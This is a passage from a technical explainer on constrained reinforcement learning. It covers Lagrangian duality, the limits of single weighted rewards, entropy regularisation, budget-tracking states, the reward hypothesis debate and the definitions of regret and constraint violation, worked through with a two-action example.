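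The proof also shows that λ* is the slope of V, which is the extra reward gained per unit of extra budget. In the example with left and right states, λ* is 2 when γ = 0 and β = 0.75, so raising the budget from 0.5 to 0.51 raises the optimal reward from 0.5 to 0.52. Someone deciding whether to loosen the budget can therefore use λ*, even though it doesn't identify a policy.

Applying the third step to a policy with the lowest possible cost, b − ζ, gives an upper limit on λ*:

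λ* ≤ (R* − R(lowest-cost policy)) / ζ

In the two-action example, this is (0.3 − 0)/0.3 = 1, which equals λ*. The weight λ* on cost can be very large only when no policy keeps its cost far below the budget.

### What maximising at λ* does and does not give

Two statements about λ* sound alike, but only one of them is true in general.

The constrained optimum maximises reward minus λ* times cost. By strong duality, the highest value of the Lagrangian L at λ* is R*. The constrained optimum has an L of at least R*, so it attains the maximum. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) state in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that the constrained optima are a subset of the maximisers at λ*.

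The false claim is that maximising reward minus λ* times cost returns the constrained optimum. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the argument for this claim "seriously flawed" and refutes the claim by contradiction. Suppose that every maximiser at λ* solved the CMDP. With λ* fixed, the maximisation is an ordinary MDP, which always has a deterministic solution. That deterministic policy would then also solve the CMDP, but no deterministic policy does so in the two-action example.

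With one constraint, a mixture of two deterministic policies can match the constrained optimum. Since L is linear in the occupancy measure, the mixture's score is a weighted average of the two policies' scores, which can equal the maximum only if both scores do. So both deterministic policies, and every mixture of them, tie with the optimum at λ*. On the plot of costs and rewards, these policies make up the edge that contains the optimum.

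How far a maximiser can be from the optimum follows from the definition of L. If π is any maximiser at λ*, then R(π) − λ*(C(π) − b) = R*, so

R(π) − R* = λ*(C(π) − b)

When λ* is positive, a maximiser earns more than R* if its cost exceeds the budget b and less if its cost is below b, so it solves the constrained problem only if its cost is exactly b. Someone who knows λ* and can search the tied policies for one with cost b can therefore find the answer, but that search uses the constraint again.

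*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares the situation to rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with equal probability, Alice's expected winnings are zero whatever she does, so always playing rock is one of her best responses. But if she always plays rock, Bob can switch to paper and win every round. She can ensure that he gains nothing by switching only if she also plays each move with equal probability.

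In the CMDP, the opponent who chooses λ plays Bob's role. At λ = 1, every policy in the two-action example scores 0.3. The opponent can reduce the score of "always fast" by raising λ, and the score of "always safe" by lowering λ. But a policy that chooses fast with probability 0.3 scores 0.3 for every λ.

Solving the dual problem gives the optimal value R* of the constrained problem but not, in general, an optimal policy. Paternain and colleagues do not make this distinction when they write that, because the constrained problem has no duality gap, its solution "can be obtained by solving" the dual. The same four researchers explained the difference two years later in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) call the mistake of expecting the dual to give the policy too "the scalarization fallacy". They also note that the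 mistake does little harm when the budget is extreme, because either the reward or the cost then dominates the problem.

### A monitoring problem with three states

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues give an example with two constraints, in which an agent must monitor two regions. The three states are a base, region 1 and region 2. From the base, the agent must go to one of the regions. From a region, it can stay or return to the base. In the long run, it must spend at least one third of its time in each region and, subject to that, should spend as much time as possible at the base.

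The agent incurs the first cost at every step outside region 1 and the second at every step outside region 2. The long-run average of each cost must be at most 2/3. The reward is 1 at the base and 0 elsewhere.

The two regions take up at least two thirds of the time, so the agent can spend at most one third at the base. It reaches this maximum by choosing each of the two available actions with probability 1/2 in every state. It then spends one third of its time in each state, because it leaves each region for the base as often as it arrives from there.

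There is now a weight for each cost, λ₁ and λ₂. If we add the constant λ₁ + λ₂, which affects all policies equally, the combined reward is 1 at the base, λ₁ in region 1 and λ₂ in region 2. The best policies for the weighted sum are then:

| Weights | Best policy for the weighted sum | Time at base | Time in region 1 | Time in region 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both below 1, λ₁ larger | Alternate between base and region 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
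| λ₁ above 1 and above λ₂ | Stay in region 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both equal to 1 | Every policy | Any | Any | Any |

The cases in which λ₂ is larger are the same with the two regions exchanged. If the weights are equal but below 1, the agent can alternate between the base and either region, but it then spends half its time at the base, which is too much. If they are equal and above 1, it never returns to the base. When both weights are 1, the combined reward is 1 everywhere, so a learning program cannot use it to choose between actions. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues conclude that, in this case, finding an optimal policy among the maximisers is as hard as solving the original problem.

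In the abstract of their paper, they claim that the optimal policy "cannot be induced by any linear combination of rewards". This is too strong if it means that the optimal policy maximises no weighted sum, since it does maximise the one with both weights equal to 1. In their formal remark, they claim only that there are CMDPs in which no choice of weights makes the set of maximisers equal to the set of constrained optima. The monitoring problem is an extreme case, because for any choice of weights the maximisers include either no constrained optimum or every policy.

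With two constraints, Ross's theorem would give an optimal policy that randomises in at most two states. In this example, however, an agent that starts at the base and uses a stationary policy has to randomise in all three. If it always chose the same region from the base, it would never visit the other. If it goes to region 1 with probability q, equal frequencies require it to leave region 1 with probability q and region 2 with probability 1−q, so both of those choices are random too. The theorem doesn't apply because a policy that stays in whichever region it reaches has two groups of recurring states, and the theorem allows only one.

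An agent that remembers its recent moves does not need to randomise. It can go from the base to region 1, stay for one more step, return to the base, then do the same in region 2. Each state takes up two steps of this six-step cycle.

### Looking beyond weighted sums

The proof by contradiction for the two-action example does not require the reward to be a weighted sum. For any reward that depends only on the state and action, some deterministic policy is optimal, so no such reward can make p = 0.3 the only best policy.

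In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) apply this argument to a wider class of problems, in which the aim is to minimise a convex function of the occupancy measure. This class includes CMDPs and the task of exploring an environment as evenly as possible. Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some of these problems no fixed reward has exactly the right set of maximisers. In the exploration task, for example, a deterministic policy may be unable to spread its visits evenly enough.

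Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, want the single reward to match the constrained problem's ranking of all policies, not just its optimum. They argue that learning programs in complex environments rarely reach the optimum, so the reward should also favour the better of two imperfect policies. They rank every feasible policy above every infeasible one. Within those groups, they rank feasible policies by reward and infeasible ones by how close they come to meeting the constraint.

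In the two-action example, the best policy in this ranking has p = 0.3, with worse policies on both sides. The expected value of a single reward is linear in p, so it rises, falls or stays constant over the whole range from 0 to 1 and can't peak at 0.3.

Skalse and Abate prove that this failure is almost universal. No single reward reproduces the constrained ranking unless the reward and the constraint rank all policies the same way, no policy gets below the budget, or every policy meets it. They also show that if a ranking depends only on the policies' totals and some single reward reproduces it, a weighted sum does too, so considering other kinds of single reward would not help.

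The requirement is strict, though, and a user who only wants one good policy may not need it. Skalse and Abate point out that any deterministic stationary policy is optimal for some reward. So when the constrained optimum is deterministic, some reward makes it optimal, but that reward may be hard to write down without already knowing the policy.

### Why more data does not help

When a learner estimates λ* and then trains a policy with the estimate as a fixed weight, a small error in the estimate can cause a large error in the result, unlike in most statistical problems. In the two-action example, an estimate of 0.99 leads to "always fast", which exceeds the budget by 0.7. An estimate of 1.01 leads to "always safe", which loses all of the achievable reward of 0.3. Estimates of 0.999999 and 1.000001 would have the same effects.

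Suppose the learner estimates the reward of fast by averaging n observations with symmetric measurement noise. Since λ* is fast's reward divided by its cost, which is known to be 1, the learner uses this average as the weight. The typical error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the estimate remains as likely to be too low as too high. So whether n is ten or ten million, about half of such learners will exceed the budget by 0.7 and the other half will earn nothing.

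The estimated weight can still be used to estimate the optimal reward. The highest value of the Lagrangian is 1 − 0.7 × 0.99 = 0.307 at λ = 0.99 and 0.303 at λ = 1.01, both close to the true optimal reward of 0.3. This upper bound changes continuously with λ, but the policy that attains it changes abruptly. A learner can therefore estimate the optimal reward accurately and still have a policy that is far from achieving it within the budget.

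The data are accurate enough to find a good policy. Suppose the learner estimates the cost of fast at 0.99 instead of 1. Solving the linear programme with this estimate gives p = 0.3/0.99 ≈ 0.303, which puts the true cost over budget by only 0.003. With the same 1% error, the estimated weight is 1/0.99 ≈ 1.01, and the best policy for that weight is "always safe". Methods that keep adjusting λ while they learn can also find a good policy, because they can average policies from both sides of the jump.

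In larger finite problems, the cost of the best policy for the weighted sum is a step function of λ. It stays constant while the same corner is best and drops when the next corner becomes best. *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024) establishes the corresponding structure for tracking several information sources from a distance, where the optimal value of the Lagrangian is piecewise linear in λ and the constrained optimum is either one deterministic policy or a mixture of two. It has to be a mixture when the budget falls between the costs of two adjacent steps.

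An experiment in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) may show such a jump in practice. The task is to reach a goal, with separate penalties for entering lava and for battery use. The experiment tested nine fixed lava weights between 0 and 1. When the weighted penalties were added to the reward, even the smallest non-zero weight, 0.01, brought lava visits close to their minimum. None of the nine weights produced an intermediate rate of lava visits.

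This is weaker evidence than the two-action example. The sweep included no weight between 0 and 0.01, where the change could have been gradual. The result also depended on how the program combined the objectives. When it weighted each objective's advantages (measures of how an attempt compares with others in its group) and the battery penalty was active, weights up to 0.5 suppressed lava visits less strongly. Some of the abruptness may therefore come from the training method rather than the geometry of the problem.

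### When only deterministic policies are allowed

So far, the constrained optimum has at least been among the maximisers at λ*. If the policy must be deterministic, even that can fail.

Suppose that the two-action example has a third action, "detour", with reward 0.25 and cost 0.3. Its cost equals the budget, and the only other feasible action, safe, earns 0. So detour is the best feasible deterministic policy. For a weighted sum to select it, its combined reward of 0.25 − 0.3λ would have to be at least as high as those of the other two actions:

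- Detour matches or beats safe when 0.25 − 0.3λ ≥ 0, so λ must be at most 0.83.
- Detour matches or beats fast when 0.25 − 0.3λ ≥ 1 − λ, so λ must be at least 1.07.

No λ satisfies both conditions. For every weight, fast or safe is strictly better than detour, so no tie-breaking rule could make the method choose detour. An engineer who tried every weight would still find only fast and safe, and would have to accept a reward of 0 even though a single action within the budget earns 0.25.

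On the plot of costs and rewards, detour is the point (0.3, 0.25), just below the edge from safe to fast. A line sliding upwards always passes this point before it reaches the boundary. If randomisation is allowed, missing detour does no harm, because choosing fast with probability 0.3 and safe otherwise has the same cost and earns 0.3. Without randomisation, that mixture is unavailable, and the only achievable points are (0, 0), (0.3, 0.25) and (1, 1).

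Strong duality fails as well. The best feasible deterministic policy earns 0.25, but the lowest upper bound from the dual problem is still 0.3, at λ = 1. If detour's reward were only 0.01, it would still be the best feasible deterministic policy, and the gap would grow from 0.05 to 0.29.

The first step of the duality proof requires the average of two occupancy measures to belong to an allowed policy, but averaging two deterministic policies usually requires randomisation. For a class of problems with continuous states and actions, *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) shows that the totals achievable by deterministic policies form a convex set, even though their occupancy measures do not, and derives strong duality from that convexity. This convexity is not guaranteed in finite problems. McMahan's approximation algorithm for deterministic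 policies does not use a weight on cost, so it can still return an action such as detour.

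## When a single reward is enough

A fixed weight sometimes does find the constrained optimum, and an engineer can check whether it has. Suppose that policy π maximises R − λC for some weight λ ≥ 0, and let π′ be any feasible policy. Then R(π′) − λC(π′) ≤ R(π) − λC(π), and since C(π′) is at most b,

R(π′) ≤ R(π) + λ(b − C(π))

So if π is within the budget, it falls short of the constrained optimum by at most λ(b − C(π)). This bound is zero if λ = 0 or if π uses the budget exactly. For "always safe" at a weight of 1.01 in the two-action example, the bound is 1.01 × 0.3 = 0.303, close to the true loss of 0.3.

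A fixed weight can work in these situations:

| Situation | Weights that work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The budget does not bind | 0, or a small positive weight if several policies tie for the highest reward | Two actions, budget 1: any weight from 0 up to, but not including, 1 |
| The budget falls on a corner of the cost-reward polygon | Any weight strictly between the slopes of the two edges that meet there | Two actions plus a good detour, budget 0.3: 0.93 to 1.16 |
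| The budget equals the lowest achievable cost | Any weight above a finite threshold | Two actions, budget 0: any weight above 1 |
| The score includes a strictly concave term, such as entropy | One weight, which depends on the size of the term | Two actions, budget 0.3, entropy weight 0.1: about 1.085 |

### Budgets at a corner

If the policy with the highest reward has a cost of at most b, the constraint has no effect. For example, a driver whose quickest route involves no speeding doesn't need a penalty for speeding. When several policies tie for the highest reward, some may have costs above b. In a finite problem, a small enough positive weight on cost then selects the tied policy with the lowest cost.

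A single reward can also be enough when the budget binds, as the detour action shows. Detour costs 0.3, which is exactly the budget, and with a reward of 0.25 no weight could select it. If its reward is raised to 0.35, detour becomes a corner of the polygon. The edge from safe to detour then has slope 0.35/0.3 ≈ 1.17, and the edge from detour to fast has slope 0.65/0.7 ≈ 0.93. Every weight strictly between these slopes makes detour the single best action, so a learner can misestimate the weight by 0.1 and still get the right policy.

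A deterministic optimum does not guarantee that a single reward is enough. If detour's reward is exactly 0.3, always choosing detour solves the constrained problem. But detour then lies partway along the edge from safe to fast, so it maximizes the weighted sum only when the weight is 1, where it ties with both.

Most budgets don't match any corner exactly, but little reward is lost when the budget is close to one. If detour's reward is 0.35 and the budget is 0.32, a weight of 0.93 still selects detour, which leaves 0.02 of the budget unused. Its reward is then at most 0.93 × 0.02 ≈ 0.019 below the best achievable within the budget.

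Budgets equal to the lowest achievable cost often come from rules of the form "never do this". The cost is 1 for the forbidden event, some policy avoids the event with certainty, and b = 0. The Slater constant ζ is then 0, and a large penalty can enforce the rule. The weight λ has to exceed

(R(π) − R*) / (C(π) − b)

for every deterministic policy π that is over budget, where R* is the best reward within the budget. A problem with finitely many states and actions has finitely many such policies, so a finite weight is enough. In the two-action example with a budget of 0, the ratio is 1. If fast incurred the cost in only 1% of episodes, its expected cost would be 0.01, and the weight would have to exceed 100. Rare harms therefore need large penalties.

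With continuous actions, there may be no penalty weight large enough to enforce the budget. Suppose the action is a speed x between 0 and 1, with reward √x, cost x and a budget of 0. For any weight λ of at least 0.5, the speed that maximizes the weighted sum √x − λx is 1/(4λ²), which is positive, so the cost exceeds the budget. At λ = 10, for example, the cost is 0.0025.

### Making the best policy unique with entropy

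Adding a strictly concave term to the weighted sum removes the ties that prevent it from distinguishing a randomised optimum from other policies. If two different occupancy measures shared the highest score, their average would score higher than either because of strict concavity, which is a contradiction.

The usual choice is entropy, a measure of how random a policy's actions are. In *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) add it to the Lagrangian with a small weight τ. They note that this makes the score strictly concave in the occupancy measure, though not in the policy's action probabilities.

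In the two-action example, the score becomes

(1 − λ)p + τ[−p log p − (1−p) log(1−p)]

Setting its derivative with respect to p to zero gives 1 − λ = τ log(p/(1−p)), so the best policy chooses fast with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1−λ)/τ))

This is the logistic function of (1−λ)/τ. As λ rises, p now falls smoothly from near 1 to near 0 instead of jumping at λ = 1. Getting p = 0.3 requires a weight of 1 + τ log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 1 + 0.847τ, or about 1.085 for τ = 0.1. The original optimal weight, λ* = 1, no longer works because it gives p = 0.5 for every τ, which is 0.2 over budget.

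This doesn't contradict the proof that every reward has a deterministic optimum. That proof covers rewards that depend only on the state and action, but the entropy term also depends on the policy's probabilities.

The slope of p with respect to λ is −p(1−p)/τ, which equals −0.21/τ at p = 0.3. With τ = 0.1, an error of 0.01 in the weight therefore changes the cost by about 0.021. As τ shrinks, the smooth curve approaches the old jump:

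| τ | Weight that gives a cost of 0.3 | Cost if the weight is 0.01 too low | Cost if it is 0.01 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8473 | 0.302 | 0.298 |
| 0.1 | 1.0847 | 0.321 | 0.279 |
| 0.01 | 1.0085 | 0.538 | 0.136 |
| 0.001 | 1.0008 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

To keep the cost within 0.02 of the budget, the error in the weight must stay below about a tenth of τ. If τ is ten times smaller, the estimate must be ten times as accurate, which takes about a hundred times as many observations.

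A large τ also has a drawback, because it favors random policies even when they earn less. This doesn't show in the two-action example, where only one policy has a cost of exactly 0.3, but it does once we add detour with its original reward of 0.25. The constrained optimum never uses detour, but the entropy term gives every action some probability. With τ = 0.1 and a weight that keeps the cost at 0.3, the policy takes the detour 25% of the time and earns 0.288 instead of 0.3. With τ = 0.01, it takes the detour 0.4% of the time and loses only 0.0002, but the policy's cost is then about ten times as sensitive to errors in the weight.

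The entropy of a policy over H steps with A actions is at most H log A, which limits how much reward can be lost by adding an entropy term. Among policies within the budget, the one that maximizes reward plus τ times entropy has a total of at least R*, so its reward is at least R* − τH log A. In the detour example with τ = 0.1, this bounds the loss at 0.11, about nine times the actual loss.

Müller and colleagues also regularise the multiplier by adding τλ²/2 to the Lagrangian, which the opponent minimises. This pulls λ towards 0 and lets the solution exceed the budget. With one constraint and an upper limit on λ that does not bind, setting the derivative with respect to λ to zero shows that the excess is τλ. For the two-action example with τ = 0.1, the solution chooses fast with probability 0.40 instead of 0.3. For several constraints, they bound the violation at the regularised solution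 by

τΛ + (H²/ζ + τH log A)/Λ

where Λ is the largest multiplier they allow. Raising Λ shrinks the second term but increases the first. To bring the violation down to ε, they let Λ grow in proportion to 1/ε and τ shrink in proportion to ε². Halving the tolerated error thus means quartering τ, and the solution becomes correspondingly more sensitive to the weight. Some learning algorithms accept this trade because regularisation helps their final policy converge.

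### Adding the remaining budget to the state

An ordinary reward can also enforce a limit on the cost of every single episode, provided the state records how much of the budget is left. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, add a variable z to the state. It starts at b and changes after each step to

z ← (z − c(s, a)) / γ

Dividing by γ rescales the remaining budget to match the next step's costs, which are discounted more. With γ = 0.5 and a budget of 1, a cost of 0.4 leaves 0.6, which covers a cost of 1.2 at the next step. The decision-maker receives the usual reward as long as z is at least 0. Once z is negative, a large penalty n replaces the reward at every step.

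Sootla and colleagues prove that if the penalty is infinite and some policy has a finite score, the best policy stays within the budget with probability 1 and earns the most reward among policies that do. The enlarged problem is an ordinary MDP, so Bellman's principle applies and standard algorithms can solve it. In the earlier example of ten choices with a budget of 3, choosing fast while z is at least 1 and safe afterwards gives the fixed schedule that needs no randomisation.

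This is still a different constraint from a limit on the expectation. In the two-action example, it leaves only "always safe".

In practice the penalty must be finite, so the guarantee is only approximate. If an action adds 1 to the reward but has a 1% chance of exhausting the budget, taking it still increases the expected total when the total penalty is below 100. Very large penalties can cause numerical problems. In an experiment with a simulated double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found that raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 led to more of them, although the differences were small.

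The same environment shows why someone might want the stricter limit. Algorithms that limited only the average cost learned to favour the task from some starting positions and safety from others, so their costs varied widely. The policies that tracked the budget did better on both the task and safety. On a simpler pendulum task, they stayed within the budget in every test episode, but each test had only 100 episodes, so the results are still compatible with a violation rate of up to about 3%. On a harder navigation task, they exceeded the budget in a few episodes and, on average, performed the task less well than the algorithms that limited only the average cost.

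Because the budget is now the starting value of z, one policy can work for many budgets. Sootla and colleagues trained a policy with starting budgets drawn from 5 to 100, and it performed well at 40, 60 and 80. Tracking the remaining budget makes the state space larger. If the remaining budget can take 20 values, 100 states become 2,000. But a learner that knows the cost function can compute how z changes, so it can use one observed transition between the original states for all 20 values.

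*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar construction to a limit on expected cost. The method tracks the accumulated cost and subtracts λ times an episode's total cost from the reward if that total exceeds the budget. The paper proves that a large enough finite λ always gives a policy within the expected-cost budget, but does not prove that this policy is the best one within the budget. In the two-action example, the paper's threshold is 1/0.3 ≈ 3.3, and any λ at or above it leads to "always safe".

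Other penalties correspond to limits on the probability of exceeding the budget or on the expected excess. However, the user chooses the penalty and has to accept the resulting limit. A user who wants to choose "fast" in exactly 30% of episodes still faces the jump from "always fast" being the best policy below a penalty of 1 to "always safe" being the best above it.

Tracking the budget cannot remove this difficulty, because z records only what the current episode has spent. In the two-action example, z is always 0.3 when the decision-maker chooses, so it carries no information. Another approach puts the multiplier in the state instead of z and updates it as the process runs.

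### The dispute over the reward hypothesis

Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives two readings of it. The first is a claim about research strategy, that the field will progress fastest if it concentrates on problems with a single objective. The second is narrower, that one reward function suffices for any problem, and CMDPs count directly against it. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) lends some support to the first reading by pointing out that much of the appeal of rewards comes from how well they suit existing planning and learning algorithms, not from how much they can express.

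In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023) examine exactly when the reward hypothesis holds. They define a goal as a preference between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. They prove that a reward depending only on the latest observation and action, with a discount factor that may also depend on them, can represent this preference if and only if the preference satisfies five axioms.

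- **Completeness:** for any two distributions, the preference ranks one above the other or treats them as equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Independence:** mixing A and B with the same third distribution, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
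- **Temporal γ-indifference:** adding the same step to the start of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four axioms are the standard ones from expected utility theory. On their own, they guarantee a reward that may depend on the entire history, and the fifth makes the reward depend only on the latest step.

A constrained goal can violate independence, as the two-action example shows. With a budget of 0.3, "always safe" is better than "always fast", which is infeasible. Mixing each policy with "always safe", with a weight of 0.3 on the original policy, reverses this preference. The first mixture is still "always safe" and earns a reward of 0. The second chooses fast with probability 0.3, so it is feasible and earns 0.3.

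Continuity fails too. "Always safe" is worse than choosing fast with probability 0.3 and better than "always fast". But any mixture of the other two that includes "always fast" is over budget, so no mixture is exactly as good as "always safe". Bowling and colleagues illustrate both failures with a different example. Their illustration of the continuity failure seems to contain a misprint, because the history they call infeasible meets the constraint, but their claim is correct.

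Bowling and colleagues conclude that constrained problems do not always fit their notion of a goal, and they neither affirm nor reject the reward hypothesis as a whole. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) treats the same failure of independence as evidence against the hypothesis. Its example is an animal that gathers food while keeping its risk within a survival budget, which seems as much a goal as any other.

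Whether a single reward is enough depends partly on what the average represents. Suppose an operator runs the two-action example 1,000 times with a total budget of 300. If we treat all 1,000 runs as one long history, the limit applies to that history, and adding the remaining budget to the state gives an ordinary reward problem. The best policy chooses fast 300 times and earns an average of 0.3 per run. In this case, the limit does not conflict with independence. But if the limit applies to the odds in a single run, combining runs into a longer history does not make a single reward enough.

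Zahavy and colleagues show that reward-maximising algorithms can solve all convex problems, including CMDPs, if the reward may change, even when no fixed reward expresses the problem. One part of their method sets a reward, and another finds a good policy for it. The first part then adjusts the reward in response to that policy. The average of the resulting occupancy measures converges to a solution, although the individual policies may not.

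In the two-action example, suppose each round changes λ by 0.1 times the difference between the last policy's cost and the budget. When λ is below 1, the best policy is "always fast", and λ rises by 0.07. When λ is above 1, the best policy is "always safe", and λ falls by 0.03. λ stays near 1 only if the method chooses "always fast" in about three rounds out of ten, which is the optimal proportion.

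Skalse and Abate require a fixed reward to reproduce the whole ranking of policies. Their negative results extend beyond constraints to show that a fixed reward generally cannot give one objective absolute priority over another, or maximise the worst of several objectives. They regard their work as a practical counterpart to the axioms of Bowling and colleagues, which they consider difficult to apply. They also stress that specialised reinforcement learning algorithms can still solve many of the tasks that a single reward cannot express.

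These formal claims are compatible because they answer different questions:

| Work | What the reward has to do | May the reward change? | Result for constrained problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowling and colleagues | Match a preference over all distributions of histories | No | Fails when the goal violates an axiom |
| Zahavy and colleagues | Lead an algorithm to a solution | Yes | Works for the average of the policies |
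| Skalse and Abate | Match the ranking of all policies in a given environment | No | Fails except in degenerate cases |

A weight can give the optimal policy the highest score and still rank the other policies wrongly. With detour's reward at 0.35, a weight of 0.95 correctly makes detour the best action. But fast then scores 0.05 and safe scores 0, so a policy that is 0.7 over budget ranks above one that is within it. This matters only if training stops before reaching the optimum, because the learner may then choose the infeasible policy.

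## Choosing the guarantee: final policy, total violation, or every episode

A learner with finite data rarely finds the exact optimum, so anyone claiming that it has learned to respect a budget has to specify how close it comes, and for which policies. Over K episodes, the learner plays policies π₁, …, π_K, and it may then return one more, π̂. In the table below, [x]₊ means the larger of x and 0, R* is the best reward within the budget, and κ is a limit on the cost of a single step.

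| Guarantee | Condition | Suits |
|---|---|---|
| Final policy, relaxed feasibility | R(π̂) ≥ R* − ε and C(π̂) ≤ b + ε | Training in a simulator, when the budget has some slack |
| Final policy, strict feasibility | R(π̂) ≥ R* − ε and C(π̂) ≤ b | Training in a simulator, when the average must not exceed a fixed limit |
| Regret with signed violation | Σₖ (R* − R(πₖ)) and Σₖ (C(πₖ) − b) grow more slowly than K | Costs that even out over episodes, such as power use |
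| Regret with positive violation | Σₖ [R* − R(πₖ)]₊ and Σₖ [C(πₖ) − b]₊ grow more slowly than K | Learning on a real system that can survive some bad episodes |
| No violation in any episode | C(πₖ) ≤ b for every k | Learning on a real system where each episode affects someone else |
| No excess at any step | c(s, a) ≤ κ for every action taken | Single decisions that can do lasting harm |

Learners usually achieve these guarantees only with probability at least 1−δ, so even "strict" leaves a small chance of failure.

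### Guarantees for the final policy

An algorithm is (ε, δ)-PAC ("probably approximately correct") if, after a specified number of episodes, it returns a policy within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1−δ. In a CMDP, the definition also has to cover the cost. Relaxed feasibility lets the cost exceed its limit by up to ε, while strict feasibility allows no violation. In the two-action example with ε = 0.05, the returned policy can choose fast with any probability from 0.25 to 0.35 under relaxed feasibility, and from 0.25 to 0.3 under strict feasibility.

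A learner can turn a relaxed guarantee into a strict one by aiming for a smaller budget. If it learns with budget b − ε′ and accuracy ε′, the returned policy costs at most b. The smaller budget also lowers the best achievable reward. Mixing the optimal policy with the lowest-cost policy, which gets weight ε′/ζ, reduces cost by at least ε′ and reward by at most ε′H/ζ. Setting ε′ = εζ/(2H) therefore keeps the total loss within ε. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) uses this safety margin in its strict setting. If the number of samples grows as 1/ε², the extra accuracy multiplies that number by (2H/ζ)², which is about 44 in the two-action example.

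*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) recommends guarantees of this kind for clinical trials, vehicle controllers and policies learned from hospital records. They suit hospital records well because the data already exist, so learning from them harms nobody. In a clinical trial, the guarantee limits how many patients the learner needs but not what happens to them, so the trial also needs a guarantee that covers the learning episodes.

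### Why regret can be negative

Regret is K times R* minus the learner's total reward. No episode has negative regret in an ordinary MDP, because no policy beats the benchmark R*. In a CMDP, R* is the reward of the best policy within the budget, and a policy that breaks the budget can earn more. For example, "always fast" earns 1 per episode against a benchmark of 0.3, so 1,000 episodes of it have a regret of −700.

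A low regret means little unless the constraint violation is reported with it. In simulations by Müller and colleagues, the signed regret could fall below zero because the policies, on average, earned more reward than the benchmark while violating the constraint.

One remedy is to count only shortfalls, as in Σₖ [R* − R(πₖ)]₊. Whether this is appropriate depends on how the learner's owner gets paid. An investor may be happy to offset a poor episode with an unusually good one, even if the good one broke a rule. But if the payment for each episode is capped at R*, a good episode can't make up for a poor one, and the positive sum is exactly the money lost. Müller and colleagues discuss both cases and choose the positive sum, partly because allowing offsets would not have improved their theoretical results.

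### How violations cancel

Suppose a learner in the two-action example plays "always fast" in 300 of 1,000 episodes and "always safe" in the other 700. Each fast episode is 0.7 over budget and each safe episode is 0.3 under it, so the signed violation is

300 × 0.7 − 700 × 0.3 = 210 − 210 = 0

The positive violation is 210, because the safe episodes add nothing to it and subtract nothing from it. The table compares this learner with three others:

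| Policies over 1,000 episodes | Signed regret | Positive regret | Signed violation | Positive violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast with probability 0.3 in every episode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Always fast" in 300, "always safe" in 700 | 0 | 210 | 0 | 210 |
| "Always safe" in all | 300 | 300 | −300 | 0 |
| "Always fast" in all | −700 | 0 | 700 | 700 |

The signed sums do not distinguish a learner that has found the optimum from one that never plays a near-optimal policy. Efroni and colleagues call this "error cancellations". A bound on the positive sum implies the same bound on the signed sum, but not the other way round.

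Efroni and colleagues prove their signed bounds for every intermediate number of episodes as well as for K. That prevents a learner from starting with a long run of violations and making up for them later, but it doesn't prevent the reverse order. A learner that plays safe 700 times brings its signed violation down to −210 and can then play fast 300 times without the total rising above zero.

A bound B on the total positive violation also means that at most B/ε episodes can be over budget by ε or more, since each of them adds at least ε to the total. In the example, B is 210 and ε is 0.7, which gives a limit of 300, exactly the number of fast episodes. If B grows more slowly than K, the share of episodes that far over budget shrinks towards zero. Müller and colleagues add that a learner can achieve strict feasibility in most episodes by aiming for a slightly smaller budget, so that small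 overshoots stay within the real one.

Even the positive violation uses each policy's expected cost, so a learner that chooses fast with probability 0.3 in every episode has a positive violation of 0, despite about 300 fast episodes in 1,000. The result therefore depends on what counts as "the policy" of an episode. Suppose a learner tosses a biased coin before each episode and then plays "always fast" or "always safe". The violation is 0 if the coin toss is part of the policy, but about 210 if the policy is whichever one the toss selects. This choice arises in the algorithm by Liu, Li and Yang, where the policy for each episode is already a mixture of many policies, so their overshoots and undershoots cancel before the violation is computed.

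### Limits on every episode or every step

"No violation in any episode" usually means that every policy played has an expected cost of at most b. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also lists a stricter version, in which the realised cost must be at most b with probability 1. Sootla and colleagues enforce this version by tracking the remaining budget.

As in the earlier example with ten choices, the stricter limit does not necessarily lower the reward. In a problem from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), each move to the left adds one unit of reward and one of damage, and a move to the right ends the episode. Going left exactly five times earns 5. Going left with probability 5/6 at each step also earns 5 on average, but it exceeds 5 units of damage in (5/6)⁶ ≈ 33% of episodes.

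A limit on the probability of harm, such as "leave the safe region in at most 1% of episodes", falls between these versions. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, with a suitable cost function, a limit on expected cost implies such a constraint, but the reverse does not hold. For example, let every step outside the region cost 1. If the expected total is at most 0.01, the policy leaves the region in at most 1% of episodes. But a policy that leaves in 1% of episodes and stays outside for 100 steps each time has an expected cost of 1, so it meets the probability limit while exceeding the cost limit.

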